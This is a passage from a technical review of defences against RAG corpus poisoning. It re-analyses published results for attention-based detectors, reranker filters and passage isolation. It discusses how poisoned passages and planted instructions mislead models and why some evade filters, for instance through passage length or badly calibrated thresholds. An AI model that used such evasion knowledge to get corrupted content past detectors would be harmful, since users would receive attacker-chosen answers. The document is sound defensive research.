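Without a published false positive rate for D-SCAN, a simple model gives a rough idea of what the AUC values would mean in use. If the scores of clean and corrupted sets followed two bell curves of equal width, the share of corrupted sets caught at a false positive rate of 5% would be

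Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With ten answers, D-SCAN would catch about 69% of the corrupted sets on 2Wiki, 39% on HotpotQA and 59% on Musique. With one answer, it would catch 49%, 33% and 51%. The real scores may have a different distribution, but these figures show how much overlap is compatible with an AUC that looks high.

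Sampling more answers improves detection on every question set. On HotpotQA and Musique, increasing the number of answers from one to three gives more than half of the AUC gain from increasing it to ten, so an operator could save much of the computation by stopping at three. On 2Wiki, almost a third of the gain comes from increasing the number from seven to ten, which Ren and colleagues don't explain.

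The AUC values don't really support the ranking of passage-level features above token-level ones. Removing the passage-level features lowers the mean AUC across the three question sets by 0.068, and removing the token-level features lowers it by 0.066. The combination matters more than either kind of feature. D-SCAN with both kinds has a higher AUC from a single answer than either reduced version has in the table.

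The prompted Qwen2.5 7B comes close to D-SCAN without training on any attacks. Its F1 is 0.005 to 0.019 lower than the full version's and higher than the one-answer version's on all three question sets. D-SCAN's AUC is higher in every case, so its scores separate clean from corrupted retrievals better. Part of the difference in F1 could come from the choice of cutoff.

Ren and colleagues didn't include the AV Filter as a baseline, so we can't tell from their results whether a trained combination of features works better than attention variance alone. D-SCAN's AUC isn't directly comparable to the average CIR of 0.78 because the measures, the attacks counted and the share of planted passages all differ. A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same retrieved sets.

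PoisonedRAG is the only attack in the D-SCAN experiments, and its passages differ in length from the clean ones here too. Kumar and Sahaym separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly by word count alone, well above D-SCAN's AUC, so D-SCAN evidently doesn't recover the length exactly. Dividing attention by length may even hinder D-SCAN. If a planted passage of 119 to 162 words draws the same total attention as a clean one of 100 words, its attention density is only 62% to 84% as high. A classifier could still learn to use this difference.

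A detector that relies on passage length can fail badly when the length changes. Kumar and Sahaym's detector learned from medical texts that short passages were likely to be planted. When they lengthened the planted passages with scrambled text, it missed 98.8% of them. After they removed passage length from its inputs, it missed only 2.6%. The same test would be useful for D-SCAN, although attention statistics can reflect length even when length is not itself an input.

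### Can attention reveal an attack that failed?

D-SCAN also detects failed attacks, though less well than successful ones. This could be useful to an operator, because a failed attack still means someone has tampered with the corpus, and the same passage might succeed with another question or model.

The overall AUC combines the results for the two groups. If p is the share of attacks that succeed, and the same clean sets serve as the comparison for both groups, then

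AUC(all) = p · AUC(successful) + (1 − p) · AUC(failed).

The overall AUC can be high even when the AUC for failed attacks is considerably lower, especially if most attacks succeed. For example, if half the attacks succeed and the AUC is 0.83 overall and 0.90 for successful attacks, it is 0.76 for failed attacks.

Ren and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention is a signature of poisoned passages, whether or not the attack succeeds, and that attacks succeed because these passages take over the model's attention. The first claim weakens the second, because concentration also occurs in failed attacks and so isn't enough to make an attack succeed. It might still contribute, since the signal is stronger in successful attacks, but the experiment doesn't test whether it does.

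Differences in the text between planted and clean passages could also explain why failed attacks are detectable. A planted passage has the same length, direct wording and close match to the question whether or not the attack succeeds. One could test this by writing passages in the same style that give the correct answer and measuring how often D-SCAN flags them. If it flagged them about as often as the false ones, it would be detecting the style of writing rather than the corruption.

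### Newer models and other signals

All the identification rates come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Ren and colleagues studied attention patterns in one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B. These results are weak evidence about the much larger systems in use in 2026. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, the two newest open models, Llama 3.1 and the distilled DeepSeek model, had the lowest mean rates. The signal may be weaker in newer models, but each model's rates cover a different selection of successful attacks, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

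*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) uses embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, to look for planted passages that support one another. Across seven embedding models, the AUC for separating poisoned from clean queries was between 0.657 and 0.740. Combining several statistics in a logistic classifier raised the AUC by only 0.003, or by 0.015 when the classifier included interactions between them. Under the bell-curve model above, these AUCs would mean catching only about 14% to 23% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. The paper describes its values as specific to the test procedure, so they don't establish that attention is the better signal.

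Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, tested a more direct measure of influence on six language models and three question sets. Their detector, TRACE, finds words that repeatedly have a strong influence on the answer across the retrieved passages, then checks whether those words affect the model's prediction. They report strong detection performance and can also recover the attacker's target answer. They tested a wider range of models than either attention study, but TRACE depends on influential words that recur across passages, so it may suit attacks with several planted passages better than attacks with one planted passage in ten.

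## Does removing the flagged passages restore the right answer?

The Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) restores many of the right answers lost to an attack, but it also loses some right answers when there is no attack. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests with passages from Google, one corrupted passage in ten lowered the mean accuracy of five models from 62.5% to 42.4%. The filter raised accuracy under attack to 54.7%, recovering about three fifths of the loss. On clean retrieved sets, it lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 58.5%. These figures are averages of the published results for each model and question set, with attention counted over all tokens (α = ∞).

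### The filter step by step

The AV Filter takes a question, the k retrieved passages, the corruption fraction ε and the threshold δ. It then works as follows:

1. Run the model on all k passages and sort the passages by the attention they receive.
2. Run the model on the sorted passages, and compute each passage's NPAS and the attention variance.
3. If the variance is at most δ, stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the passage with the highest NPAS.
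5. Go back to step 2, unless the filter has already removed a share ε of the passages.

The model answers the question from the passages that remain.

In the earlier example, one of ten passages has an NPAS of 28% and the others have 8% each. The variance is 36, which exceeds the threshold of 26.2, so the filter removes the first passage. With ε = 0.1, the filter can remove only one of the ten passages, so it stops without checking the variance again. With ε = 0.2, it would run the model on the other nine passages and compute new shares. If each passage then had 11.1%, the variance would be 0 and the filter would stop.

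Choudhary and colleagues report that the sorting in step 1 reduces the recency effect and also amplifies unusual attention. The amplification would make sense if the sorting puts the most attended passage last.

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the filter can remove at most one passage, and the attacker in the main tests plants exactly one, so the defender in effect knows how many passages are planted. If the filter finds the planted passage, nothing hostile remains, and if it makes a mistake, it loses only one clean passage. In practice, an operator would have to guess ε. If the guess is too low, at least one planted passage stays in the prompt, and if it is too high, the filter can remove several clean ones.

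### How many times does the model run?

The filter runs the model once for sorting, once for each check of the variance, and once more after the last removal to write the final answer. Choudhary and colleagues describe reading attention weights as efficient because it needs "no extra forward passes", but this is true only of reading the weights.

At ε = 0.1, a query therefore takes three runs if the filter removes a passage. It takes two if the filter removes nothing, because the model has already answered from the final set of passages. In general, the filter needs up to ε·k + 2 runs, or six for ε = 0.4 and ten passages. Each run must produce a complete answer, since NPAS adds up the attention from all the answer's tokens.

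The extra computation is modest for a five-token answer, and well below the eleven runs needed to leave out each of ten passages in turn. It would matter more for a model that writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The user also won't see the final answer begin to appear until the earlier runs have finished.

### Where does the threshold come from?

Choudhary and colleagues calculated δ from the attention variances of clean RealtimeQA sets, using Llama 2:

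δ = mean + standard deviation = 26.2.

By the one-outlier formula, a single passage exceeds this threshold only if it receives about 25% of the attention, or two and a half times an equal share.

The table shows how the false positive rate changes with the threshold. The second column gives the attention share a lone outlier must have to exceed the threshold. The next two columns give the rates for RealtimeQA in multiple-choice form, RealtimeQA and NQ, in that order.

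| Threshold δ | Share needed | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.5% | 0.18 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.21 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 26.2 | 25.4% | 0.11 / 0.26 / 0.36 | 0.09 / 0.24 / 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 26.4% | 0.11 / 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.06 / 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 29.0% | 0.09 / 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.24 | 0.17 |

If the variances of clean sets followed a bell curve, about 16% would lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. For Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, the combination used to set the threshold, the filter removed a passage from 24% of clean sets. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so chance could explain part of the gap. Sorting could also explain part of the gap if the threshold came from unsorted sets.

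### Does the filter remove the planted passage?

Among attacks that worked without a defence, the filter's detection accuracy averages 0.86, compared with 0.10 for random removal. This supports Choudhary and colleagues' claim in their lay summary that the filter catches the corrupted passage "most of the time".

The average covers only Mistral and Llama 2, the two models for which attention variance worked best in the distinguishability game. Detection accuracy could well be lower for Llama 3.1 and the distilled DeepSeek model. Detection accuracy also depends on the attack. It averages 0.94 for planted instructions and 0.78 for PoisonedRAG passages, but only 0.68 for PoisonedRAG passages on NQ. The lowest single value is 0.47, for Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions when the filter counts only the top five tokens in each passage.

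The filter can remove a planted passage even when the corrupted set doesn't have a higher variance than its clean counterpart. For planted instructions on NQ, with Mistral and all tokens counted, the corrupted set had the higher variance in only 48% of cases, yet the filter removed the planted passage in 83%. For the filter to work, the planted passage must receive the most attention and the corrupted set's variance must exceed 26.2. Clean NQ sets often have a high variance already, so a corrupted set can easily meet both conditions even when its variance is lower than the clean set's.

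Removing the planted passage doesn't always remove the target answer. PoisonedRAG passages succeeded against an undefended Mistral on 23.4% of RealtimeQA questions, and the filter removed the planted passage in 92% of those cases. The passages the filter missed could account for an attack success rate of at most 1.9%, but the measured rate was 8.6%. The other 6.7 points must come from answers that still contained the target after the removal, or from questions on which the attack had failed without the filter.

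Both explanations are plausible. A short target such as "3" can appear in an answer by accident, and a failed attack could succeed once the filter removes a clean passage containing the right answer. Measuring how often the target appears in answers generated from clean sets would help distinguish them.

### Accuracy with and without the filter

The next table compares results with no defence and with the filter, using passages from Google. Each cell gives the two percentages in that order, averaged over the three question sets. The robust accuracy and ASR columns also average over planted instructions and PoisonedRAG passages. The filter counts all tokens.

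| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71.7 → 66.0 | 52.8 → 62.5 | 24.1 → 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.3 → 61.7 | 37.8 → 59.8 | 45.8 → 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 → 57.7 | 36.3 → 52.1 | 18.5 → 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 49.0 → 47.7 | 33.7 → 41.2 | 19.9 → 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 → 59.5 | 51.3 → 58.0 | 23.8 → 6.9 |

The filter lowered the ASR and raised robust accuracy for every model. The gain varied a lot between tests, as the robust accuracies below show ("MC" means multiple choice).

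| Model | RealtimeQA MC, instruction | RealtimeQA MC, PoisonedRAG | RealtimeQA, instruction | RealtimeQA, PoisonedRAG | NQ, instruction | NQ, PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 → 76.2 | 62.2 → 73.8 | 52.2 → 65.0 | 50.0 → 56.8 | 40.8 → 50.2 | 52.0 → 52.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.4 → 68.8 | 62.8 → 72.0 | 5.8 → 60.2 | 57.4 → 56.8 | 10.6 → 49.4 | 56.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0 → 42.2 | 30.6 → 36.4 | 48.4 → 68.2 | 21.0 → 57.4 | 34.6 → 53.8 | 41.0 → 54.4 |
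| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 26.0 → 29.3 | 23.6 → 27.6 | 24.3 → 50.3 | 46.3 → 53.0 | 33.3 → 38.6 | 48.6 → 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 → 63.8 | 43.6 → 50.8 | 52.4 → 61.2 | 55.6 → 61.4 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 56.4 → 58.8 |

Accuracy rose in 27 of the 30 tests. The three tests of Llama 2 with planted instructions account for about a third of the total gain, because that model was so easy to mislead. Without them, the mean gain falls from 12.3 to 9.0 percentage points.

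The filter did the most harm for Llama 2 on NQ with PoisonedRAG passages, where it lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 51.8%. The attack succeeded for only 5.8% of the questions without a defence and 3.6% with the filter. When an attack rarely works, removing clean passages by mistake can lower accuracy more than the attack would.

Choudhary and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 55.7% on multiple-choice questions, which matches the mean from these tables if the best of the three values of α is picked for every test. An operator has to choose α before the attack, and using a single value throughout gives a lower mean, between 53.4% and 54.5%. The difference is small, but it favours the filter on all three question sets.

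### Do the target answers become right answers?

Removing the flagged passages does not always restore the right answer. Averaged over the 30 tests, the filter changes the shares of right, target and other answers as follows.

| | Right | Contains the target | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 42.4% | 26.4% | 31.2% |
| With the filter | 54.7% | 7.0% | 38.2% |

The share of target answers falls by 19.4 points, but the share of right answers rises by only 12.3 points. On balance, about six in ten of the lost target answers become right answers, and the rest become other wrong answers or refusals.

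This is probably due more to the clean passages than to the filter. Without an attack or a filter, the models failed to answer 37.5% of the questions correctly, and removing a planted passage can't help with those.

When GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions with PoisonedRAG passages, the filter reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 25.0% to 6.8%, but accuracy rose only from 43.6% to 50.8%. The share of answers that were neither right nor the attacker's target rose from 31.4% to 42.4%.

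A defence can therefore have a very low ASR and still be of little use. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives an extreme example from a system that answers questions about building rules. One configuration had an ASR of zero, but it answered only 20% of the queries and got 16.7% right. Another had an ASR of 2.3%, answered every query and got 85.7% right. The paper recommends reporting the share of queries answered alongside ASR and accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues report accuracy, which rules out such an extreme result for the AV Filter, but they don't separate refusals from other wrong answers.

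### The weak results for the distilled DeepSeek model

The AV Filter works least well for the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Without a defence, planted instructions succeeded for 33.0% of the questions in NQ. With the filter, they succeeded for 29.3% when it counted the top five tokens of each passage, 24.0% with the top ten and 19.3% with all tokens. With the top five, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 33.6%.

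Against PoisonedRAG passages, counting only the top five tokens raised the ASR slightly, from 17.0% to 20.3% on RealtimeQA and from 7.3% to 9.0% on NQ. These increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the filter helped.

The cause may be that the model reasons before it answers, since long outputs dilute NPAS. Choudhary and colleagues don't test this explanation, but computing NPAS from the final answer alone would be a simple way to do so. The question matters because many newer models also reason at length.

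### Other kinds of false content

Choudhary and colleagues also tested three more content attacks on Mistral, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. With all tokens counted, the mean ASR across the models and the three question sets fell from 35.2% to 3.7% for the Paradox attack and from 20.6% to 2.9% for Misinformation Attack.

For CorruptRAG, which presents the wrong answer as a recent update, the mean attack success rate fell only from 25.6% to 12.7%. Most of the remaining successes were against Llama 2. On RealtimeQA, the attack worked against that model for 63.4% of the questions without a defence, 38.8% when the filter counted all tokens, and 15.4% when it counted only the top five. But on the multiple-choice form, the attack succeeded more often with the top five tokens (39.8%) than with all tokens (18.8%), so no single value of α worked well in both cases.

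*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of an attention-based defence in which existing attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 16.7% on NQ, but bypass rates of up to 51.6%. Some planted passages therefore got through even when the attack failed.

### GPT-4o with Mistral's attention weights

Choudhary and colleagues use Mistral 7B, a small open model, as a stand-in for GPT-4o. This adds two runs of Mistral 7B to each query but no extra run of GPT-4o.

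The stand-in was effective against attacks, reducing GPT-4o's mean ASR from 23.8% to 6.9%, close to the 6.1% that the filter achieved for Mistral. On NQ with planted instructions, the ASR fell from 33.0% to 11.4% with all tokens and to 2.6% with the top five. Mistral had followed these instructions less often than GPT-4o, so its attention must sometimes have exposed a passage that it did not obey. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that a planted passage can draw attention even when the attack fails.

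With the filter, GPT-4o lost more accuracy on clean sets than any other model, 6.3 points on average. A passage that receives most of Mistral's attention may be the one GPT-4o needs. Oddly, in several tests with the filter, GPT-4o was more accurate under attack than on clean sets. On multiple-choice questions, it answered 63.8% correctly when the attacker had planted an instruction and 59.6% correctly on clean sets.

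This can happen because the filter can remove only one passage. If it removes the planted passage, all nine clean passages stay in the prompt. On a clean set, it can only remove a clean passage, and it chooses the one the model was using most.

### How much accuracy does the filter cost on clean sets?

Choudhary and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls by 4–6% on average. This is fair for the tests with Google passages, where the mean loss across all five models and all values of α is 3.6 percentage points. They report the same range for Wikipedia passages, where the mean loss over all settings is 4.9 points, but that mean combines very different results.

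The table gives the clean accuracy on Wikipedia passages, then the ASR for planted instructions without the filter and with it at two values of α.

| Model and questions | Clean accuracy: none / α = 5 / α = ∞ | ASR, instruction: none / α = 5 / α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 51.0 / 40.0 / 51.0 | 69.0 / 8.0 / 13.4 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ | 59.0 / 43.0 / 59.0 | 55.8 / 11.0 / 26.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA | 36.0 / 27.0 / 36.0 | 90.2 / 11.4 / 44.0 |
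| Llama 2 7B, NQ | 46.0 / 34.0 / 46.0 | 85.6 / 6.4 / 45.6 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 45.6 / 45.0 / 44.2 | 78.8 / 9.8 / 17.8 |
| GPT-4o, NQ | 47.4 / 48.2 / 47.6 | 69.4 / 5.8 / 29.6 |

With α = 5, the filter gives the two open models strong protection against planted instructions, but they lose between 9 and 16 points of clean accuracy, two or three times the stated average. The lay summary's claim that the filter "preserves accuracy on normal questions" therefore does not hold for them. With α = ∞, they lose no clean accuracy, but planted instructions still succeed for up to 45.6% of the questions.

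The loss at α = 5 probably comes from removing useful passages. A Wikipedia retriever may return only one passage with the right answer, and that passage then attracts the most attention in a clean set. Mistral's results on HotpotQA fit the decoy explanation. With α = 5, the model answered 53.0% of questions correctly when the attacker had planted an instruction, compared with 40.0% on clean sets.

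GPT-4o lost almost no clean accuracy on Wikipedia passages, even though Mistral's attention was also used to filter its passages. GPT-4o may have been able to answer some of the questions from memory, but that can't fully explain the result, because it lost several points on NQ with Google passages.

The unchanged accuracy at α = ∞ suggests that the filter removed very little from the clean Wikipedia sets. All four values for the open models are identical with and without the filter, which would be unlikely if it had removed a passage from a quarter of the sets. False positive rates for Wikipedia would settle this, but Choudhary and colleagues don't report them.

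Passage length may explain why so many planted instructions survive. In a sample of the Wikipedia passages used with the NQ questions, Kumar and Sahaym found a median length of 81 words. A planted NQ instruction averages 150 characters, or about 25 words. If nine clean passages have 80 words each, a 25-word instruction must draw about ten times as much attention per word as they do to reach a 25.4% share, compared with three times as much if all the passages are the same length. Counting only the top five tokens largely removes this effect of length and gave a lower ASR for planted instructions in all six tests.

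The results for PoisonedRAG passages depend less on α. Their ASR ranged from 6.8% to 17.6% with α = 5 and from 5.4% to 28.6% with α = ∞, which counts all tokens. The two highest rates with α = ∞ were for Llama 2. For the other two models, α = ∞ worked slightly better than α = 5.

### Does the threshold transfer?

Choudhary and colleagues varied the threshold δ between 10 and 40 on multiple-choice questions and found that the attack success rate and robust accuracy stayed relatively stable. They conclude that the threshold generalises well to new settings. An operator who sets it somewhat too high or too low should therefore still stop most of the attacks they tested.

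The test covers one question set, one value of α and one random seed. It measures performance only under attack, so it doesn't show what happens to clean sets. If planted passages usually push the variance far above 40, the filter will remove them at any of these thresholds.

The false positive rates are less favourable. At the same threshold of 26.2, the highest rate is four times the lowest. The rate varies little with the model but a great deal with the questions, and even the form of the answer affects it. The two forms of RealtimeQA seem to use the same clean passages, since the average length is identical, yet the open form has more than twice as many false positives. A threshold estimated on one type of question therefore doesn't give a predictable error rate on another.

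Choudhary and colleagues estimated the threshold with all tokens counted (α = ∞) but also used it for α = 5 and α = 10, which poses a similar problem. The top five tokens of a passage are a small and uneven sample of its attention, so clean sets could easily have a higher variance at α = 5. This would help explain why the open models lose so much clean accuracy on Wikipedia at α = 5 and none at α = ∞. The published false positive rates cover only α = ∞.

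Kumar and Sahaym's tests of other filters show that a fixed setting can work much worse on one corpus than another. TrustRAG, whose first stage groups similar passages using fixed cutoffs, removed 1.4% of the clean passages from medical texts but 66.5% from financial ones. For another filter, they re-estimated the threshold for each corpus from the clean passages retrieved for only 20 queries, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%. The actual rate stayed between 6.5% and 11.5% across four corpora.

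An operator could do the same with attention variance by running the model on clean retrieved sets from its own corpus and setting δ at a chosen percentile of their variances. At the 95th percentile, for example, the filter would remove a passage from 5% of clean sets. The sets have to include the kinds of question that users ask and go through the same sorting and α as in normal use. Lowering the false positive rate would probably mean missing more attacks, and Choudhary and colleagues report detection accuracy only at the original threshold.

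### What if one retrieved set in a hundred is corrupted?

Suppose a system handles 10,000 queries and an attacker has corrupted the retrieved sets of 100 of them. With the average detection accuracy of 0.86, the filter removes the planted passage from 86 sets. With the average false positive rate of 0.24, it also removes a passage from 2,376 of the 9,900 clean sets. The share of correct flags is

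86 / (86 + 2,376) ≈ 3.5%.

On questions like those in NQ, where the false positive rate is 0.36, the share would be about 2.4%. If half the sets were corrupted, as in the balanced pairs that Ren and colleagues used to test D-SCAN, the share would be 78%. The calculation is approximate because the detection accuracy of 0.86 counts only attacks that would have succeeded.

The filter would be close to useless as an alarm. Someone investigating its flags would look at about 28 clean sets for every corrupted one, and refusing to answer after each flag would block almost a quarter of ordinary queries.

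Removing a passage lowers accuracy much less than refusing to answer does. For Mistral and Llama 2 with Google passages, the filter removed a passage from 24% of the clean sets on average, but accuracy fell by only 5.2 points, or about one right answer lost for every five false removals. Some of that loss may come from the sorting, which changes the order of the passages in every set.

Those losses still add up when attacks are rare. If the averages for all five models applied to the 10,000 queries, the filter would prevent about 19 target answers and add 12 right answers among the 100 attacked queries. It would lose about 395 right answers among the 9,900 others. The filter would raise overall accuracy only if attackers had corrupted at least

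4.0 / (4.0 + 12.3) ≈ 24%

of the retrieved sets, where 4.0 is the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points and 12.3 is the gain under attack. For GPT-4o, the figure is about 48%, and for Llama 3.1 it is 11%.

A target answer is often worse than an ordinary mistake because the attacker has chosen it to serve some purpose. In this example, though, an operator would have to consider it about 20 times as bad as an ordinary mistake to justify running the filter on every query. That weighting could be reasonable for questions about medicines or payments but is harder to defend for general search.

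The trade-off is better on Wikipedia passages with all tokens counted. There, the filter lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points on average and raises accuracy under attack by 17 points, so it would improve overall accuracy if more than about 1% of the sets were corrupted. The mean attack success rate over both attacks is still 23%.

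## How does attention compare with other ways of finding corrupted passages?

When one passage in ten is corrupted, attention works much better than a perplexity filter or a warning in the prompt, but only slightly better than deleting the passage most relevant to the question. Answering from each passage separately stops more attacks than the AV Filter, but often reduces accuracy somewhat. An outside test with two planted passages found that several competing methods did better than the AV Filter against PoisonedRAG.

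### Looking for suspicious text

A perplexity filter assumes that an attacker's text reads less naturally than ordinary text. For a passage with tokens x₁ to x_L, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/L) Σ_j ln P(x_j | x₁ … x_{j−1})).

A passage's perplexity is 10 if a language model gives every token a probability of 0.1, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of 0.001, as it might for random characters. Choudhary and colleagues tested a filter that always removes the passage with the highest perplexity.

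Gradient-based Masked Token Probability (GMTP) uses the gradients of the retriever's similarity score to find the tokens that do most to match the passage to the question. It then hides only these tokens and has another model predict them from the surrounding text. A very low probability suggests that an attacker inserted the token to get the passage retrieved. This should work well on strings tuned to the retriever, but less well on fluent false passages, because their key words fit the surrounding text.

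FilterRAG measures the share of a passage's words that are related to the question, and removes passages above a threshold. Suppose 10 of the 25 words in a planted instruction come from the question, compared with 8 of the 80 words in a clean passage. The shares are 40% and 10%, so a threshold between them would remove only the instruction. The method depends on attackers copying the question into the passage.

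A warning prompt leaves all the retrieved passages in place. It tells the model that some may be designed to mislead it and relies on the model to recognise them.

The table shows the ASR, in per cent, against several simple defences that Choudhary and colleagues tested, averaged over three models (Mistral, Llama 2 and GPT-4o) and three question sets. One passage in ten was corrupted.

| Defence | Planted instruction | PoisonedRAG | Paradox |
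|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 18.9 | 35.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 15.9 | 20.1 | 38.0 |
| Warning prompt | 39.2 | 18.3 | 33.8 |
| Remove the most relevant passage (ColBERTv2) | 4.2 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Remove the most relevant passage (T5) | 11.4 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| AV Filter, all tokens | 7.8 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

The perplexity filter stopped many planted instructions but was slightly worse than no defence against the two content attacks. Language models write the false passages in those attacks, so the passages have low perplexity under another language model. The filter probably removed a clean passage in most cases, which left fewer clean passages to counter the false one.

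The warning did little on average, but its effect varied by model. It cut the success rate of planted instructions against GPT-4o from 28.7% to 14.0%, while the rate against Llama 2 stayed at about 75%. A warning can only help if the model can tell planted instructions from the operator's, which may be easier for newer models than for any in this test.

### Deleting the most relevant passage

The two relevance filters in the table use rerankers, models that sort retrieved passages by how well they match the question. ColBERTv2 compares the question's tokens with the passage's tokens, while the T5 model reads the question and passage together. A normal system keeps the highest-scoring passages. Choudhary and colleagues instead deleted the top passage, reasoning that a planted passage gets a high score because it contains a clear answer.

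This crude rule worked nearly as well as the AV Filter. Over all 27 tests, the mean ASR was 7.4% with ColBERTv2 and 6.1% with the AV Filter. Against planted instructions, ColBERTv2 had the lower ASR of the two in eight of nine tests. In the ninth, Llama 2 on NQ, the perplexity filter had an ASR of 6.4% and the AV Filter 9.2%, although Choudhary and colleagues list the AV Filter as the best. They attribute the rerankers' success to the planted instruction containing the question word for word.

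That explanation doesn't apply to PoisonedRAG, because the passages in this test don't contain a copy of the question. ColBERTv2 still reduced the ASR from 18.9% to 7.1%, almost the same as the AV Filter's 6.8%. A reranker doesn't use the model's answer or its attention weights, so for this attack, much of the AV Filter's benefit is possible without measuring which passage influenced the answer. Attention probably depends partly on how directly a passage answers the question.

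This would also explain some of the AV Filter's errors on clean sets, where both methods will tend to pick the one passage that states the right answer plainly.

But attention is more than a compute-intensive measure of relevance. Against the Paradox attack, the AV Filter had the lowest ASR in all nine tests, with a mean of 3.7% compared with 11.1% for ColBERTv2. Some of these planted passages must have received the most attention even though the reranker did not rank them as the most relevant.

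The comparison also favours the rerankers because they delete a passage from every retrieved set, whereas the AV Filter acts only when the attention variance exceeds its threshold. A reranker used this way would therefore have a false positive rate of 100%. Choudhary and colleagues report only the ASR for these filters, so the loss in accuracy is unknown. It could be large when only one passage contains the right answer. A fairer test would give the rerankers a threshold too, for example by having them delete the top passage only when its score is far above the others.

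### Answering from each passage alone

Certified Robust RAG, the method that Choudhary and colleagues treat as the main rival to theirs, doesn't try to find the corrupted passage. Xiang and colleagues designed it to limit what any single passage can do. Its keyword version works as follows:

1. Run the model once for each passage, giving it the question and that passage only.
2. Extract the keywords from each reply and count how many replies contain each one.
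3. Keep the keywords whose count exceeds the number of passages the attacker may control.
4. Give the remaining keywords to the model to write the final answer.

In the Sagrada Família example, suppose four clean passages each lead to the reply "5", the planted one leads to "3", and the other five each lead to "I don't know". If one corrupted passage is allowed for, a keyword must appear in at least two replies to be kept, so "5" stays and "3" is dropped. The planted passage affects only its own reply, however much attention it attracts.

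There are two exceptions. If no keyword has enough replies, the method uses all of them, and if no reply contains a keyword, the model answers from memory.

A second version, called decoding, combines the model's token predictions from the separate runs instead of counting keywords. It was less accurate than the keyword version in most tests.

The next table compares the keyword version with the AV Filter on passages from Google. All figures are percentages averaged over three question sets. The figures under attack are also averaged over planted instructions and PoisonedRAG passages. The AV Filter counts all tokens.

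| Model | Clean accuracy: none / keyword / AV | Robust accuracy: keyword / AV | ASR: keyword / AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71.7 / 55.0 / 66.0 | 53.3 / 62.5 | 4.5 / 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.3 / 55.7 / 61.7 | 52.7 / 59.8 | 4.3 / 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 / 61.3 / 57.7 | 59.2 / 52.1 | 5.2 / 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 49.0 / 42.0 / 47.7 | 40.2 / 41.2 | 2.7 / 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 / 62.6 / 59.5 | 62.0 / 58.0 | 3.2 / 6.9 |

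Choudhary and colleagues report that the keyword version has the lower ASR in 23 of 30 settings and the lower robust accuracy in 17. Their count of 23 includes one tie and is based on the AV Filter's best value of α in each setting. When all tokens are counted in every setting, the keyword version has the lower ASR in 24 settings and ties in one, and it has the lower robust accuracy in 17, as they report.

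On average, the keyword version has a lower ASR than the AV Filter (4.0% vs. 7.0%) and slightly lower robust accuracy (53.5% vs. 54.7%). The difference in accuracy is too small to show which method is better, and which one is more accurate clearly depends on the model. Under attack, the AV Filter is 7 to 9 points more accurate with Mistral and Llama 2, while the keyword version is 4 points more accurate with GPT-4o and 7 points more accurate with Llama 3.1. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the keyword version is also more accurate on clean sets. The abstract's claim of up to about 20% higher accuracy than the baselines describes the AV Filter's best case. In its worst case, Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions with PoisonedRAG passages, it was 21.6 points less accurate than the keyword version.

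Both extremes come from the multiple-choice test, where the results look odd. The decoding version has exactly the same robust accuracy and ASR on the multiple-choice and open forms of RealtimeQA, for all four models and both attacks. The keyword version's results differ by at most 3 points between the two forms. Without a defence, the results differed a great deal. One possible explanation is that the isolation methods answered the multiple-choice questions without seeing the options. If so, the largest differences between the methods partly reflect the answer format. Without the multiple-choice test, the AV Filter's mean robust accuracy is 55.0% and the keyword version's is 53.2%.

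*RAGSentinel* (2026) also found that isolating passages stops most PoisonedRAG attacks. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 38% with no defence and 6% with Certified Robust RAG, which isolates passages. The paper's own defence reduced it to 3%.

For ten passages, isolation needs ten runs plus one for the final answer, while the AV Filter needs two or three. The difference in computing time may be smaller than the difference in the number of runs, because each of the ten runs processes only one passage and all ten can run in parallel.

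### Does isolation fail when an answer needs several passages?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that isolation "fundamentally fails" on questions such as those in HotpotQA, because they found that the model replies "I don't know" to each passage on its own. For example, working out where a film's director was born may require both a passage that names the director and another that gives the director's birthplace.

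Their own accuracy figures don't support such a strong claim. The table gives results on HotpotQA with passages from Wikipedia. The figures for accuracy under attack are averages across planted instructions and PoisonedRAG passages. The AV Filter counts the top five tokens.

| Model | Clean accuracy: none / keyword / AV | Robust accuracy: none / keyword / AV | ASR: none / keyword / AV |
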